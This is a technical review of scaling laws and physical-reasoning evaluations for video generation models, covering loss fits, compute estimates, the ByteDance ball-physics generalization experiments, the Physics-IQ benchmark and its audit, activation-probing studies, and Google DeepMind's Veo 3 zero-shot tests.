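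With both settings tuned, the loss followed this formula, in which T₀ and N₀ are fitted constants:

L(T, N) = (T₀/T)^0.29 + (N₀/N)^0.32 + 0.4856

The first term is the penalty for too little training, and the second is the penalty for too small a network. If a tenfold increase in compute is split equally between training and network size, giving about 3.2 times the tokens and 3.2 times the parameters, 71% of the first penalty and 69% of the second remain. This corresponds to b ≈ 0.15, close to the 0.14 reported by Henighan and colleagues despite the different training method.

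Yin and colleagues tested the formula on two larger runs. The measured loss was within 0.03% of the prediction for a model with 1.07 billion parameters trained on 10 billion tokens, and within 0.15% for one with 0.72 billion parameters trained on 140 billion tokens. The second run took 5.85 × 10²⁰ FLOP, almost a hundred times the largest budget they had used to find the best model size.

These errors look tiny partly because they are percentages of the total loss, including the floor that no model can get below. In the same group's test on still images, the predicted loss was 0.6414 and the actual loss was 0.6340, an error of 1.2%. But the fitted floor was 0.6183, so the predicted reducible loss was 0.0231 and the actual one was 0.0157, which makes the prediction 47% too high.

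With batch size and learning rate tuned, the measured minima gave a best model size N that grew with compute C as N ∝ C^0.41, and the loss formula gave N ∝ C^0.43. With both settings fixed, the same two methods gave inconsistent exponents of 0.52 and 0.36. At 10²² FLOP, the measurements with fixed settings imply a best size of about 4 billion parameters, while the tuned loss formula implies about 2.4 billion, 40% fewer, with a similar loss. The smaller model is also cheaper to run. Loss is fairly flat near the best size, so a developer can use an even smaller model with little increase in loss.

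Yin and colleagues warn that higher resolutions and larger models may need new fits. They also kept the learning rate constant throughout each run, whereas developers often lower it towards the end.

### Driving videos, and why one network is not enough

Two years later, Besnier, Cao and colleagues (2026) at Valeo's AI laboratory objected that the earlier video study had relied on pretrained models, which might distort the scaling. For *How Far Can 5,500 Hours of Driving Take You?*, they trained models from scratch on 5,500 hours of footage from car cameras. They made more than 200 runs, with models of 1.6 million to 1.1 billion parameters. Their exponent for compute was 0.154, so a tenfold increase in compute leaves 70% of the reducible loss.

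They then used the law to plan a model with 9 billion parameters. The predicted loss was 0.0753 and the actual loss was 0.0781, a miss of 3.6%, or about 12% of the predicted reducible loss. They suspect that the learning rate caused the miss, since they had to lower it partway through to keep training stable. *VaViM and VaVAM* (2025) made the same kind of prediction more accurately for another driving model, which generates video autoregressively. The predicted loss for the version with 1.2 billion parameters was within 0.06% of the actual loss.

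The driving fits also show how much a single network gains from longer training. Each model size has a floor below which more training cannot lower its loss. For the model with 1.1 billion parameters, the floor is 0.078. Its loss was 0.083 after 10 million training clips, and the fitted curve gives 0.079 after 100 million. Using about the same extra compute mostly for a larger network gave the big model's loss of 0.0781. The difference is small, but the smaller network would then have almost nothing left to gain, whereas the larger one's floor is about 0.075. If OpenAI's three Sora clips did come from one network, they would show only this kind of improvement, which shrinks as training continues.

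Repeating clips during training raised the loss surprisingly little. In one experiment, Besnier and colleagues kept the amount of training fixed but cut the footage from 5,500 hours to 55, so that a model with 135 million parameters saw each clip close to 200 times. The loss rose from 0.0939 to 0.0980, a smaller increase than halving the size of the network caused. Larger models would presumably run short of new material sooner.

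### Where the fits disagree

A scaling law's exponent is hard to interpret without its floor, the loss that no amount of compute would remove, and nobody can observe the floor directly. The clearest example comes from *Abra* (Chickering, Lin and colleagues, 2026), a Luma AI study of still-image models. It trained six models with 60 million to 2 billion parameters, using about 10¹⁹ to 10²² FLOP. With the smallest model included, the fit has an exponent of 0.037 and a floor of 0.387. Without that model, the exponent is 0.014 and the floor is practically zero. Both formulas give a loss of about 0.615 at 10²¹ FLOP, but 37% of that loss is reducible under the first and 99% under the second. The two curves agree wherever there is data and still differ by only about 1% at 10²⁴ FLOP. A claim such as "70% of the reducible loss remains" therefore depends on a floor that the data may hardly constrain,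 so it is safer to predict the total loss.

Design can also shift the whole scaling curve. *Chimera* (Ge, Jiang et al., 2026), a study from Adobe, replaced most of the compute-heavy attention layers with a mechanism that needs less compute and made the network sparse. Its model used 7.3 times less compute to reach the same training loss as a comparable model built like Wan 2.1. Someone who saw only the two losses might overestimate the newer model's training compute by that factor.

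The groups also disagree about how to spend a tenfold increase:

| Fit | Best model size grows as | Parameters at 10× compute | Tokens at 10× compute |
|---|---|---|---|
| Henighan and colleagues, small video | C^0.71 | 5.1× | 1.9× |
| *HunyuanVideo*, images | C^0.56 | 3.7× | 2.7× |
| *HunyuanVideo*, video after images | C^0.36 | 2.3× | 4.3× |
| Yin and colleagues, video | C^0.43 | 2.7× | 3.7× |
| Chickering and colleagues, images | C^0.50 | 3.1× | 3.2× |
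| Ge and colleagues, video | C^0.54 to C^0.56 | 3.5× to 3.7× | 2.7× to 2.9× |

Some of the spread reflects real differences in method, such as starting from an image model, and some is uncertainty. When Ge and colleagues refitted one of their estimates to random subsets of their video runs, the middle 80% of the exponents ranged from 0.47 to 0.80. Two developers who each follow their own scaling law could both increase compute tenfold and end up with quite different networks.

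For images, at least, it is safer to make the model too small than too large. Chickering and colleagues found the lowest loss at about 200 image tokens per parameter, ten times the usual figure for language models. At equal compute, training a smaller model on twice the recommended amount of data raised the loss by less than 0.5%, but undertraining a large model raised it much more.

### How much compute large video models have used

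Few of the sources on large video models state a total in FLOP. The table combines published figures with estimates derived from them:

| Model | Training compute | Basis |
|---|---|---|
| Largest test run of Yin and colleagues | 5.9 × 10²⁰ FLOP (7 PF-days) | Published |
| Driving model of Besnier and colleagues | about 1.7 × 10²¹ FLOP (20 PF-days) | Published compute for 10 million clips, scaled to 12 million |
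| Final model of Ge and colleagues | about 2 × 10²² FLOP (240 PF-days) | 600 H100-days, assuming 40% of peak speed |
| *HunyuanVideo*, first image and video stages | about 1.3 × 10²³ FLOP (1,500 PF-days) | Fitted laws, solved for 13 billion parameters |

The HunyuanVideo estimate assumes that Tencent trained at the fitted optimum. For 13 billion parameters, the image law gives about 6 × 10²² FLOP and the video law about 7 × 10²². The matching token counts are roughly 740 billion for images and 920 billion for video, and using them in 6ND gives nearly the same compute. Later stages at higher resolution would add to the total, possibly a lot.

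Even so, HunyuanVideo was trained with almost two orders of magnitude more compute than the driving model, the largest run in which anyone tested a prediction from these video diffusion laws, so extending the laws even to HunyuanVideo is a long extrapolation.

Yin and colleagues report that Meta's Movie Gen has 30 billion parameters and was trained on a cluster of 6,144 H100 chips, but its total compute also depends on how long the cluster ran. At 40% of peak speed, the cluster would perform about 2 × 10²³ FLOP a day, more than the estimated total for HunyuanVideo. OpenAI gave only compute ratios for Sora and no compute figures for Sora 2, so outsiders can only guess how many factors of ten separate the two in compute.

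### What a predicted loss leaves out

Validation loss averages error over every patch, clip and noise level, and most of that average has nothing to do with the abilities in dispute. In the five-second clip of 75,600 patches from the Wan example, a ball coming out from behind a wall might fill 20 patches. If the model's error on those patches is ten times the average, the loss for the clip rises by 0.24%. If one validation clip in a hundred contains such a moment, the overall loss rises by 0.0024%, about a sixtieth of the error in Yin and colleagues' second test. A model could therefore gain or lose object permanence without any visible bend in the loss curve.

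Averaging over noise levels also hides differences between parts of the task. When there is little noise, the ball is still visible in the mixture, so the network doesn't have to predict where it went. It has to predict how the scene develops only when the noise is high. Chickering and colleagues fitted separate scaling laws to ten bands of noise in their image models and found a different exponent for each, so some parts of the task keep improving after others have levelled off.

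Other measures of quality do not track the loss exactly either. In the same study, several standard scores for generated images also followed power laws, but the best way to divide compute between data and network size depended on the score. Data had to grow faster than the network for two scores that compare generated pictures with real ones, while the opposite held for a score of how well pictures match their captions. In the driving study, the model with 9 billion parameters beat the one with 1.1 billion on three of four quality scores but did worse on the fourth, a measure of video quality. In the Rubik's Cube experiment, Guo and colleagues even found a larger model that had lower loss than a smaller one but was less accurate on the cube.

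Small gains in loss can still matter. When Henighan and colleagues retrained their image generators to classify photographs, classification kept improving with model size even after the image-generation loss had nearly stopped falling. They concluded that the last small part of the reducible loss may hold much of the meaning in a picture. A 1% drop in loss might bring sharper leaves or better recognition of what is in the scene.

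Besnier and colleagues report both loss and behaviour, which is rare. They generated a difficult five-second clip with models of different sizes. Models with fewer than 20 million parameters got the general layout right but quickly lost track of objects. The 135-million-parameter model correctly showed a car turning left but could not keep the motion coherent, and the 1.1-billion-parameter model broke down after about 2.5 seconds, the length of its training clips. Only the 9-billion-parameter model kept the scene coherent to the end. One clip can't show how reliable any of the models is. The scaling law predicted a loss of 0.0753 for the largest model before training began, but it didn't predict whether the model could keep a street scene coherent for five seconds.

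## The ByteDance experiments on learning physical laws

In *How Far is Video Generation from World Model* (2025), Kang, Yue and colleagues from ByteDance, Tsinghua University and the Technion tested OpenAI's suggestion that scaling video models leads to simulators of the physical world. They trained models of several sizes on videos from a simple physics simulator, so they knew exactly what the training data contained and what should happen in every test. They measured the motion in the generated videos, because a validation loss can't show whether balls bounce the way real balls do. The models were almost perfect in situations within the range of their training videos, and they improved with scale on new combinations of familiar objects. Outside the training range they failed, and neither larger models nor more data helped.

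### A world of coloured balls

The simulator, Box2D, computes motion in a flat world 10 units wide and 10 units high. Each video has 32 frames of 128 × 128 pixels, a tenth of a second apart. It shows one of three kinds of motion: a ball moving horizontally at constant speed, two balls colliding head-on without losing energy, or a ball with some horizontal speed falling in an arc. All balls have the same density, so their mass can be inferred from their size. The model receives the first three frames, which contain enough information to work out the rest, and generates the other 29.

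In the training videos, the balls have radii between 0.7 and 1.5 and speeds between 1 and 4. For the in-distribution tests, Kang and colleagues chose new values within those ranges. For the out-of-distribution tests, they used smaller or larger balls, speeds below 0.8 or between 4.5 and 6, or both.

The ByteDance researchers trained diffusion transformers with 22.5, 89.5 and 310 million parameters on 30,000, 300,000 and 3 million videos of each kind of motion. An appendix gives lower figures for the two smaller datasets. They also tried a model with 456 million parameters on the constant-speed videos. They used an encoder and decoder from an earlier training run and kept both fixed. Encoding and decoding a simulator video added almost no error, so any large mistakes had to come from the transformer.

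To score a generated video, a program finds each ball by its colour and takes the average position of its pixels as the centre. It then calculates velocity from the change in position between frames. If the centre moves from 3.00 to 3.25 in a tenth of a second, the velocity is 2.5. The velocity error is the average gap between these measurements, v, and the simulator's true values, v̂:

e = (1 / (N × |T|)) × Σ |v − v̂|

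Here N is the number of balls, |T| is the number of usable frames, and the sum runs over all balls and usable frames. The program skips frames in which a ball is partly out of view and, for collisions, frames before the impact. Because pixels are coarse, the program measures an error of about 0.010 even in the simulator's own constant-speed videos, so no model can be expected to do better.

### Inside and outside the training range

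On constant-speed motion within the training range, the smallest model trained on the smallest dataset had an error of 0.022. The 310-million-parameter model trained on 3 million videos reached 0.012, which is close to the limit of the measurement. A steady error of 0.012 would put the ball about half a pixel out of place over the 2.9 seconds the model generates. Errors for collisions and falling balls also decreased consistently as models and datasets grew.

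Outside the range, the same 310-million-parameter model had an error of 0.427, about 35 times its error inside the range. By the end of the clip, a steady error of that size would put the ball an eighth of the picture's width from where it should be. The 89.5-million-parameter model's error went from 0.433 to 0.328 to 0.358 as its dataset grew from 30,000 to 3 million videos, with no steady trend. The 456-million-parameter model did no better.

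These experiments varied dataset size more than training compute. Every model trained for 100,000 steps with 256 videos per step, or 25.6 million videos in total, counting repeats. A model trained on 30,000 videos therefore went through each one about 850 times, while a model of the same size trained on 3 million went through each about nine times with the same compute. Compute changed only with the number of parameters, by a factor of about 14 between the smallest model and the 310-million-parameter model. Training for three times as long gave similar results.

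### New combinations of familiar objects

For the combination tests, Kang and colleagues switched to PHYRE, a simulator in which objects fall, collide, roll and tip over. Each scene contains a red ball and objects of four other types, chosen from a set of eight that includes jars, standing sticks and fixed bars. This gives 70 possible combinations. The team reserved ten for testing and trained models on 6, 30 or 60 of the others, with 100,000 videos of each combination. All objects start at rest, so the model receives only the first frame.

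The program could no longer measure velocities reliably with five irregular objects in a scene, so ten people watched the videos and judged from their first impression whether each one obeyed the laws of physics. When trained on 6 combinations, the 456-million-parameter model produced abnormal videos in 67% of tests on new combinations. The share fell to 18% with 30 training combinations and to 10% with 60.

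| Test | What grew | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Inside the training range, constant speed | Parameters from 22.5 to 310 million and videos from 30,000 to 3 million | Velocity error fell from 0.022 to 0.012 |
| New combinations | Training combinations from 6 to 60, with 456 million parameters | Abnormal videos fell from 67% to 10% |
| New combinations | Parameters from 89.5 to 456 million, with 60 combinations | Abnormal videos fell from 24% to 10% |
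| Outside the training range, constant speed | Videos from 30,000 to 3 million, with 89.5 million parameters | Velocity errors of 0.433, 0.328 and 0.358 |

The largest improvement in the table, a drop in the abnormal share from 67% to 10%, took no extra training compute. All the PHYRE models trained for a million steps, so training on 60 combinations repeated each video a tenth as often as training on 6. A model with five times the parameters, which needs roughly five times the compute, also cut the abnormal share, from 24% to 10%. Kang and colleagues conclude that developers should increase the diversity of combinations and not just the volume of data. That is plausible, but the number of videos grew tenfold along with the number of combinations, so the experiment doesn't separate their effects.

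A video could also pass this test without being correct. In one example, whether a ball fit through a gap depended on a difference of about a pixel, and the model generated a believable video with the wrong outcome. The 10% is therefore the share of videos that looked wrong to people, and the share that departed from the simulator may be higher.

### Copying the nearest example

Kang and colleagues then looked at how the models failed. In one experiment, they trained a model only on videos of balls moving from left to right at speeds from 2.5 to 4, and tested it on slower balls. The generated balls sped up towards the training range. When the training data also contained mirrored videos, in which balls moved from right to left, a slow ball sometimes reversed direction straight after the opening frames. This reversal breaks the laws of motion, but it makes sense if the model was imitating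 a training video that looked similar.

They call this behaviour "case-based" generalization: the model continues a video the way the most similar training examples continued. A model that had learned the law of inertia would instead keep the ball moving at whatever speed it had. The two are hard to tell apart inside the training range, because there is always a closely similar example to follow.

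To find out what counts as "similar", the team trained models on data in which two attributes always went together. In one experiment, every ball was red and every square was blue. The test videos reversed these pairings. When a video began with a blue ball moving at constant speed, the model turned it into a blue square immediately after the third frame. It also turned red squares into red balls. In all 1,400 test cases, the model kept the colour and changed the shape to match.

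When the team compared the other attributes in pairs, the model tended to preserve color over size, size over velocity, and velocity over shape. For example, after training on slow red balls and fast blue ones, a model kept a slow blue ball blue but made it move much too fast. When all the balls were red, so that color and speed no longer conflicted, the predictions were accurate. The order stayed the same when the team replaced the encoder with one from CogVideo, an open video model.

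The likely explanation is the number of pixels that have to change. If a square is as wide as a ball, turning one into the other changes only the corners, an area equal to about 27% of the ball. Changing the colour affects every pixel of the ball. To check this, the team replaced the square with a ring, which differs from a ball across its whole middle. After training on red balls and blue rings, the model turned some red rings into red balls and others into blue rings. The order is therefore not fixed and might differ for other objects.

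A model that copies from its training examples can still generate new scenes. One model was trained on videos of a blue square moving while a red ball stood still, and on videos of the ball bouncing off a wall while the square stood still. It could then correctly generate both movements at once. But when the bouncing videos in another training set didn't include a red ball, the model sometimes generated videos in which the red ball vanished after a collision. A web-trained model that makes objects disappear might be failing for a similar reason.

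### Whether scaling alone is insufficient

Kang and colleagues conclude that "naive scaling is insufficient to discover physical laws". One objection is that their models were tiny. The team's encoder is based on Stable Diffusion's, which shrinks height and width by a factor of 8, so a clip has at most 16 × 16 × 32 = 8,192 tokens. By the 6ND rule, training the 310-million-parameter model took at most about 5 PF-days, less than 1/300 of the estimate for HunyuanVideo. A flat result over a 14-fold range of compute is weak evidence about models far outside that range. GPT-3's arithmetic scores stayed flat over a much wider range before they jumped.

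But extra compute was unlikely to help in this test, because the largest models were already close to perfect inside the training range and further training had hardly any error left to remove. Countless rules fit the motion of balls at speeds from 1 to 4 but make different predictions for a ball at speed 6. The training data doesn't indicate which rule is correct, and a larger network trained on it has no more information about this than a small one. To predict speed 6 correctly, a model would need a bias toward the simplest rule that didn't come from the data, and these models evidently lacked one.

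Developers of commercial models don't face quite this problem, because web video covers a huge range of speeds, sizes and materials. Coverage made a large difference in the ByteDance experiments. When the training videos contained only speeds of 1 to 1.25 and 3.75 to 4, a ball's medium speed drifted towards one of the two ranges. As the gap narrowed, the model began to get most of the missing speeds right. In the collision experiments, it also handled missing pairs of speeds well if the training data surrounded them. A web-trained model might therefore be right about most everyday events without having learned any general law, and still fail at unusual ones.

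Kang and colleagues tested one model pretrained on web video, Stable Video Diffusion, after training it on their constant-speed videos for another 300,000 steps. Its error was 0.051 inside the training range and 0.908 outside it, compared with 0.014 and 0.358 for their own 89.5-million-parameter model. So pretraining on web video did not fix the large error outside the range. However, the model also did worse inside the range, and the long training on a narrow set of clips may have overwritten some of what it had learned from the web.

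Motamed and colleagues, who built a physics test with real footage, read the same experiments more optimistically, citing them as evidence that video models can learn specific physical laws if the dataset is large enough. They expect larger and more diverse video datasets to keep improving the models' physics. Both readings fit the data, since Motamed and colleagues emphasise the models' success within the range of their training data, while Kang and colleagues emphasise their failure beyond it. I think the experiments are good evidence that more compute on the same range of situations doesn't teach a model what happens outside that range. They provide much less evidence about scaling when the range of data grows too.

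### Large models on real footage

Motamed and colleagues avoided both the tiny models and the artificial videos in their test, Physics-IQ. They filmed 66 physical experiments twice each from three angles, for a total of 396 eight-second videos. In one scene, a row of dominoes falls, but a rubber duck in the middle interrupts the chain. A model receives the first three seconds of a video, or only the last frame of that clip, usually with a text description that doesn't reveal the outcome. It then has to generate the remaining five seconds.

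The scoring program marks every pixel that changes noticeably between frames, and then compares where movement occurs in the real and the generated video. Its basic measure is intersection over union (IoU), the area where both videos show movement divided by the area where at least one does. One version of the measure ignores timing, another compares the videos frame by frame, and a third takes into account how much movement each place sees. A fourth measure, the mean squared error (MSE), compares the pixels directly. The original score combines them like this:

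score = average of the three (IoU of model / IoU of real takes) − (MSE of model − MSE of real takes)

The "real takes" are the two recordings of the same experiment, which differ slightly by chance. Their overlap is only 0.678 when timing is ignored, so a model with an overlap of 0.339 earns half marks on that part of the score. The result is multiplied by 100, so a perfect score is 100.

In the first round of tests, in January 2025, the best model scored 29.5 and Sora came last with 10.0, although Sora's videos looked the most realistic. When Google's Gemini 1.5 Pro had to pick the generated video out of a pair, it was right only 55.6% of the time for Sora, where guessing would give 50%. But Sora often cut to a different camera angle, which lowers the score even if the physics is right. The finding that realism and physics are unrelated is also based on only eight models, so a correlation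 would have to reach about 0.71 in either direction to be statistically significant.

Scores have since risen a lot:

| Model and date of test | Input | Original Physics-IQ score |
|---|---|---|
| Sora, January 2025 | One frame | 10.0 |
| VideoPoet, January 2025 | Video | 29.5 |
| Sora 2, October 2025 | One frame | 42.8 |
| Sora 2, April 2026 | One frame | 12.7 |
| Cosmos 3 Super, June 2026 | One frame | 43.8 |
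| Cosmos 3 Super, June 2026 | Video | 59.7 |

*Cosmos 3* (2026) reports the scores for Cosmos 3 Super, a model from Nvidia. They rose to 48.9 and 63.4, without further training, when the model generated several clips and a separate scoring method chose the best. The best score from video input has thus about doubled in a year and a half. Compute may have contributed, but developers have also begun to target Physics-IQ, and some methods optimise for it directly.

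*Physics-IQ Verified*, an audit of the benchmark by Rädsch, Asano and colleagues (2026), reports both scores for Sora 2. The score fell by 30 points between October and April, although the prompts and scoring were the same. The October figure is from a single run, but the April runs differed by less than one point, so chance is an unlikely explanation. Camera movement was part of the problem, and Sora 2's score doubled to 25.3 when Rädsch and colleagues described the fixed camera and the experiment more clearly. OpenAI may have changed the prompt rewriter or another part of the service, and either change could cause such a drop without any change in training compute.

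The audit found unclear prompts for 69 of the 198 test videos, and movement unrelated to the experiment in 59. One prompt described a paintbrush rotating on a turning platform, but the platform stood still. The corrected benchmark has new prompts, removes the irrelevant movement and scores each video separately. On this version, xAI's Grok Imagine ranks first of six models with 34.8, followed by HunyuanVideo 1.5 with 33.4 and Wan 2.2 with 32.2, while Sora 2 scores 26.5. Wan 2.2 ranked first under the original evaluation. *Get the Next Moment Right* (2026), a November paper on making generated events more plausible, already uses the corrected version.

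Even a corrected score can't isolate the effect of compute. Rädsch and colleagues measured 27.8 for the smaller Cosmos 3 Nano with their improved prompts and the original scoring, well below the 43.8 for Cosmos 3 Super. The gap may not be due to scale alone, because the higher score used prompts written by a different method. Physics-IQ also compares each generated video with one outcome, so a model loses points for a different outcome that is just as possible.

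### Reading physics from the activations

A model that makes bad videos may still contain information about physics. In *The Invisible Hand of Physics*, Esmati, Nath and colleagues (2026) looked for that information in the activations, the numbers that pass between the layers of a network. They used linear probes, simple formulas that predict a label from a weighted sum of activations.

Their test videos come in pairs, one physically possible and one impossible. In an impossible video, an object might vanish behind a screen or change shape. The researchers encoded each video and ran the model's generation process backwards in 100 steps, from the clean clip to noise, recording the activations at every layer along the way. They then trained probes on 60% of the videos to tell possible from impossible, and tested them on the rest.

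Probes on a 1.3-billion-parameter version of Wan were right 81.27% of the time, averaged over two benchmarks and all layers. Probes on V-JEPA 2, the successor to the model that LeCun prefers to pixel generators, were right 71.36% of the time. Two other video generators, CogVideoX and LTX, also beat V-JEPA 2. Probes on the latents, before the transformer had processed them, did no better than guessing. The latents must already contain the information, since they are all the transformer receives about the video, but the transformer had turned it into a form that a weighted sum can read.

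The ranking may not hold in general. *Do Video Foundation Models Understand Intuitive Physics?* (Punzo, Caselli and colleagues, 2026) also used probes and found V-JEPA strongest overall, ahead of LTX. It used different benchmarks and more elaborate probes, some of which could follow changes over time. Both studies found that probes can detect some information about physics in these models, but they disagree on which kind of training produces more of it.

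Esmati and colleagues also tested their probes on Kang and colleagues' videos of falling balls. The probes recovered the starting position almost perfectly from all three video generators. They explained 88% of the variation in starting speed for Wan and at least 99% for the other two. This shows that the models encode a ball's speed when given the full video, but not that they could predict where a ball with an unfamiliar speed will go.

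Kneifl, Skalski and colleagues (2026), in *Does Physics Live in the Activations?*, went further with larger models, including the 14-billion-parameter version of Wan 2.1. They gave the models a clean first frame and a simulator video buried in noise. Even when the noise hid how fast a ball was rolling, probes could read its speed from Wan's activations. They could also read the strength of gravity, which no single frame reveals. The information was mainly in the 1–2% of tokens on and around the object. Some probes still worked when the researchers changed the background, the camera angle or the shape of the object, so those probes did not rely only on the appearance of one scene.

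Neither study trained one design with different amounts of compute. Among Esmati and colleagues' three generators, the smallest had the most readable information about plausibility, and accuracy fell as the networks got wider. The three models also differ in many other ways, so this is weak evidence against scaling.

### How a model can encode a concept and draw it wrongly

Recognising an impossible event is easier than generating a possible one. In the probing experiments, the network receives a video that already contains the motion, though noise may partly hide it. When it generates a clip, it starts from pure noise and has to settle on a motion early, while the picture is still blurred. If the early steps send a ball through a wall, the later steps mostly sharpen that picture. The activations might then contain a clear sign that the motion is impossible, but training has taught the network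 only to remove noise, not to go back and choose a different motion.

The network may also contain information that it barely uses. *Probing Physics in Motion Diffusion Models Against Their Own Estimate* (2026) points out that a probe measures what can be decoded, not what the model uses. Esmati and colleagues checked what the model uses by adding noise to one layer of Wan at a time during generation. Plausibility suffered most around the third to fifth of its 30 layers, whereas the probes worked best at about the 22nd. Kneifl and colleagues found more direct evidence that information about one quantity does influence the video. When they changed the activations along the direction that a probe had found for rolling, the ball rolled the other way.

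Case-based generalization suggests another way that a probe could find the correct speed inside a model whose video is wrong. Suppose a model trained on speeds from 2.5 to 4 receives a ball moving at 1.5. One layer might encode the speed correctly, while later layers, trained only on fast balls, turn it into motion that is too fast. Researchers could test this by probing Kang and colleagues' models on the slow balls that the models speed up.

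If the information is there but poorly used, another tenfold increase in training compute may not be the cheapest remedy. *Predictive Structure Improves Video Diffusion Dynamics*, a project from UT Austin, Google and others, instead trains a finished video generator further, with guidance from a separate world model. The method needs no new data, and the paper reports that it makes the generator's physics more realistic.

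## Google DeepMind's study of untrained abilities in Veo 3

In a September 2025 study, Wiedemer and colleagues at Google DeepMind tested what a trained video model could do when given only a starting image and an instruction. They generated 18,384 videos, most of them to compare Veo 3 with its predecessor, Veo 2. Veo 3 could trace outlines, edit photographs, complete symmetrical patterns and solve small mazes zero-shot, meaning without examples or extra training for the task. Veo 2 did far worse on most of the same tests. The study is good evidence that video models have abilities nobody set as a training objective. But Google has not disclosed how much compute it used to train either model, so the study can't show that compute produced those abilities.

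### Four levels of ability

The researchers used Google's public service for developers. They gave it a written instruction and a picture to use as the first frame, and it returned an eight-second video at 24 frames per second. In the first part of the study, they generated twelve videos with Veo 3 for each of 62 kinds of task and judged for themselves how many solved the task.

The researchers sorted the tasks into four levels, each building on the ones before. Perception means recognising what the picture shows. Modeling means representing how the world behaves, including its physics. Manipulation means meaningfully changing the scene, and reasoning means carrying out a series of such changes to reach a goal. Solving a maze, for example, requires a model to see the maze, keep track of what is wall and what is floor, and move something along a path.

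| Level | Often solved (out of 12) | Rarely solved (out of 12) |
|---|---|---|
| Perception | Removing blur (12), tracing edges (11) | Covering each object with a flat colour (4) |
| Modeling | Reflections in a rolling metal sphere (12), a sinking stone (10) | A Bunsen burner lighting under different materials (3) |
| Manipulation | Robot hands opening a jar (12), extending a picture past its borders (12) | Colouring a black-and-white photograph (1) |
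| Reasoning | Completing a sequence of arrows (12), a 4 × 4 Sudoku (8) | A mouse finding cheese in a maze (2), popping numbered bubbles in order (1) |

Reasoning was the weakest level. Only one of the 11 perception tasks had a success rate below half, compared with nine of the 15 reasoning tasks. The result for one of those nine depends heavily on the judge's standard. When Veo 3 had to show a person getting a walnut out of an aquarium, the person used a tool successfully in 11 of 12 videos, but something passed through the glass in all but one of them.

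Wiedemer and colleagues call these rates a rough estimate. With twelve videos per task, one success is compatible with a true rate anywhere from 0.2% to 38%, and six successes with anything from 21% to 79%. The twelve videos also generally start from the same picture, so they show how much the result depends on the random seed but not whether the model can solve other problems of the same kind.

The researchers suggest that any success rate above zero is a sign that the model has the ability. This is reasonable for a task like opening a jar, where a correct video is unlikely to happen by chance, but less convincing for a puzzle with few possible answers. The 62 tasks also do not show what share of all visual tasks Veo 3 can do, because each had at least one success and the paper lists more than a dozen failures separately. Veo 3 could not tie a knot, find a word in a grid of letters or slide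 a couch through a doorway without bumping into the walls. It also showed a falling glass landing upright and unbroken, and OpenAI admitted that the first Sora had a similar problem with shattering glass.

### Best frame, last frame and the comparison with Veo 2

In the second part of the study, the researchers measured performance on seven tasks using larger sets of pictures. They usually generated ten videos per picture with each model. A program scored six of the tasks, and three people rated the results of the seventh, image editing.

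Wiedemer and colleagues found that Veo tends to keep animating a scene after the task is complete, so it may reach the right answer partway through a video and then spoil it. They therefore used two scores. The best-frame score is based on whichever frame comes closest to the correct answer, and the last-frame score is based on the final frame. The best-frame score is an upper bound, because picking the best frame requires already knowing the answer. The last-frame score may underestimate the model, but finding the last frame doesn't require knowing the answer.

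| Task and score | Veo 2 | Veo 3 |
|---|---|---|
| Edge detection, best frame in ten videos (maximum 1) | 0.57 | 0.77 |
| Edge detection, last frame, best of ten videos (maximum 1) | 0.51 | 0.74 |
| Segmentation on green, best frame in ten videos (maximum 1) | about 0.5 | 0.74 |
| Object extraction, last frame, solved at least once in ten | 63% | 93% |
| Maze, 5 × 5 grid, solved at least once in ten | 14% | 78% |
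| Maze, 7 × 7 grid, solved at least once in ten | 2% | 38% |
| Maze, 9 × 9 grid, solved at least once in ten | 2% | 12% |
| Maze, irregular, solved at least once in ten | 0% | 75% |
| Symmetry, shapes, best frame, solved at least once in ten | 20% | 88% |
| Symmetry, random patterns, best frame, solved at least once in ten | 0% | 100% |
| Analogies, colour, last frame, one attempt | 68% | 95% |
| Analogies, size, last frame, one attempt | 40% | 67% |
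| Analogies, reflection, last frame, one attempt | 23% | 29% |
| Analogies, rotation, last frame, one attempt | 22% | 19% |

The edge detection score rises with true edges and falls with false ones. A specialised system reaches 0.90. Veo 3 lost some points for drawing real details, such as leaves and tyre treads, that the annotators had left out. The segmentation score is the average overlap between the model's coloured areas and the correct outlines.

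In the object extraction task, the model has to line up all the animals in a picture against a white background, and a program counts the separate shapes in the last frame. For the mazes, a program follows a red circle through the video and rejects any attempt in which the circle crosses a wall or the goal moves. Most of Veo 2's failures were illegal moves early in the clip.

The choice of frame matters most for symmetry. The model receives a 10 × 16 grid with a pattern on the left half and has to mirror it in the 80 cells on the right without any mistakes. With last-frame scoring, Veo 3's result falls from 88% to 44% for shapes and from 100% to 72% for random patterns. Veo 2's result falls from 20% to zero for shapes and is zero for random patterns with either kind of scoring.

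The higher figures are still meaningful, because a model would almost never fill 80 cells correctly by luck, even with 192 frames to choose from. Veo 3 evidently produced the right pattern in many clips and then changed it. The higher segmentation figures are weaker evidence because the score is graded, so picking the best of 192 frames in each of ten videos can raise the result through small random differences. Neither Veo model scored above 0.56 in the last frame.

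### Ten attempts instead of one

Most of the table reports pass@10, the share of problems that a model solves at least once in ten attempts. If a model solves a problem with probability p on each attempt, and the attempts are independent, the chance of at least one success in k attempts is

pass@k = 1 − (1 − p)^k

With p = 0.14 and k = 10, this gives 1 − 0.86¹⁰ ≈ 0.78. A model with a 14% chance of solving any 5 × 5 maze on each attempt would therefore score 78% at pass@10. By coincidence, the table lists the same two percentages for Veo 2 (14%) and Veo 3 (78%). Both models had ten attempts, so the gap between them is real, but comparing a single model's pass@1 and pass@10 scores could produce the same gap.

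If all the mazes are equally hard, Veo 2's pass@10 of 14% corresponds to a success rate of about 1.5% per attempt, and Veo 3 is about nine times as likely as Veo 2 to solve a maze on a single attempt.

Real problems differ in difficulty, though. Suppose a model has a 50% chance per attempt of solving each maze in half of the set, and an 8% chance for each maze in the other half. Its pass@10 would also be about 78%, but its pass@1, the average success rate on a single attempt, would be 29%. If it solved 78% of the mazes every time and never solved the rest, its pass@1 would be 78%. For a given pass@10, pass@1 is lowest when all the mazes are equally difficult, so apart from sampling error, a pass@10 of 78% means a pass@1 of at least 14%.

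The symmetry results show how far the formula can be off. With the instruction used in the main test and scoring by the best frame, Veo 3's pass@1 was 42% for shapes and 65% for random patterns. If all the shapes were equally hard, a pass@1 of 42% would give a pass@10 of 99.6%, but the measured figure is 88%, or 22 of the 25 shapes. Veo 3 failed all ten attempts on three shapes, while the formula predicts about 0.1 such shapes. For random patterns, the formula and the measurement both give 100%. Ten attempts therefore help a lot with problems that a model sometimes solves, but they can't show that it could solve the rest.

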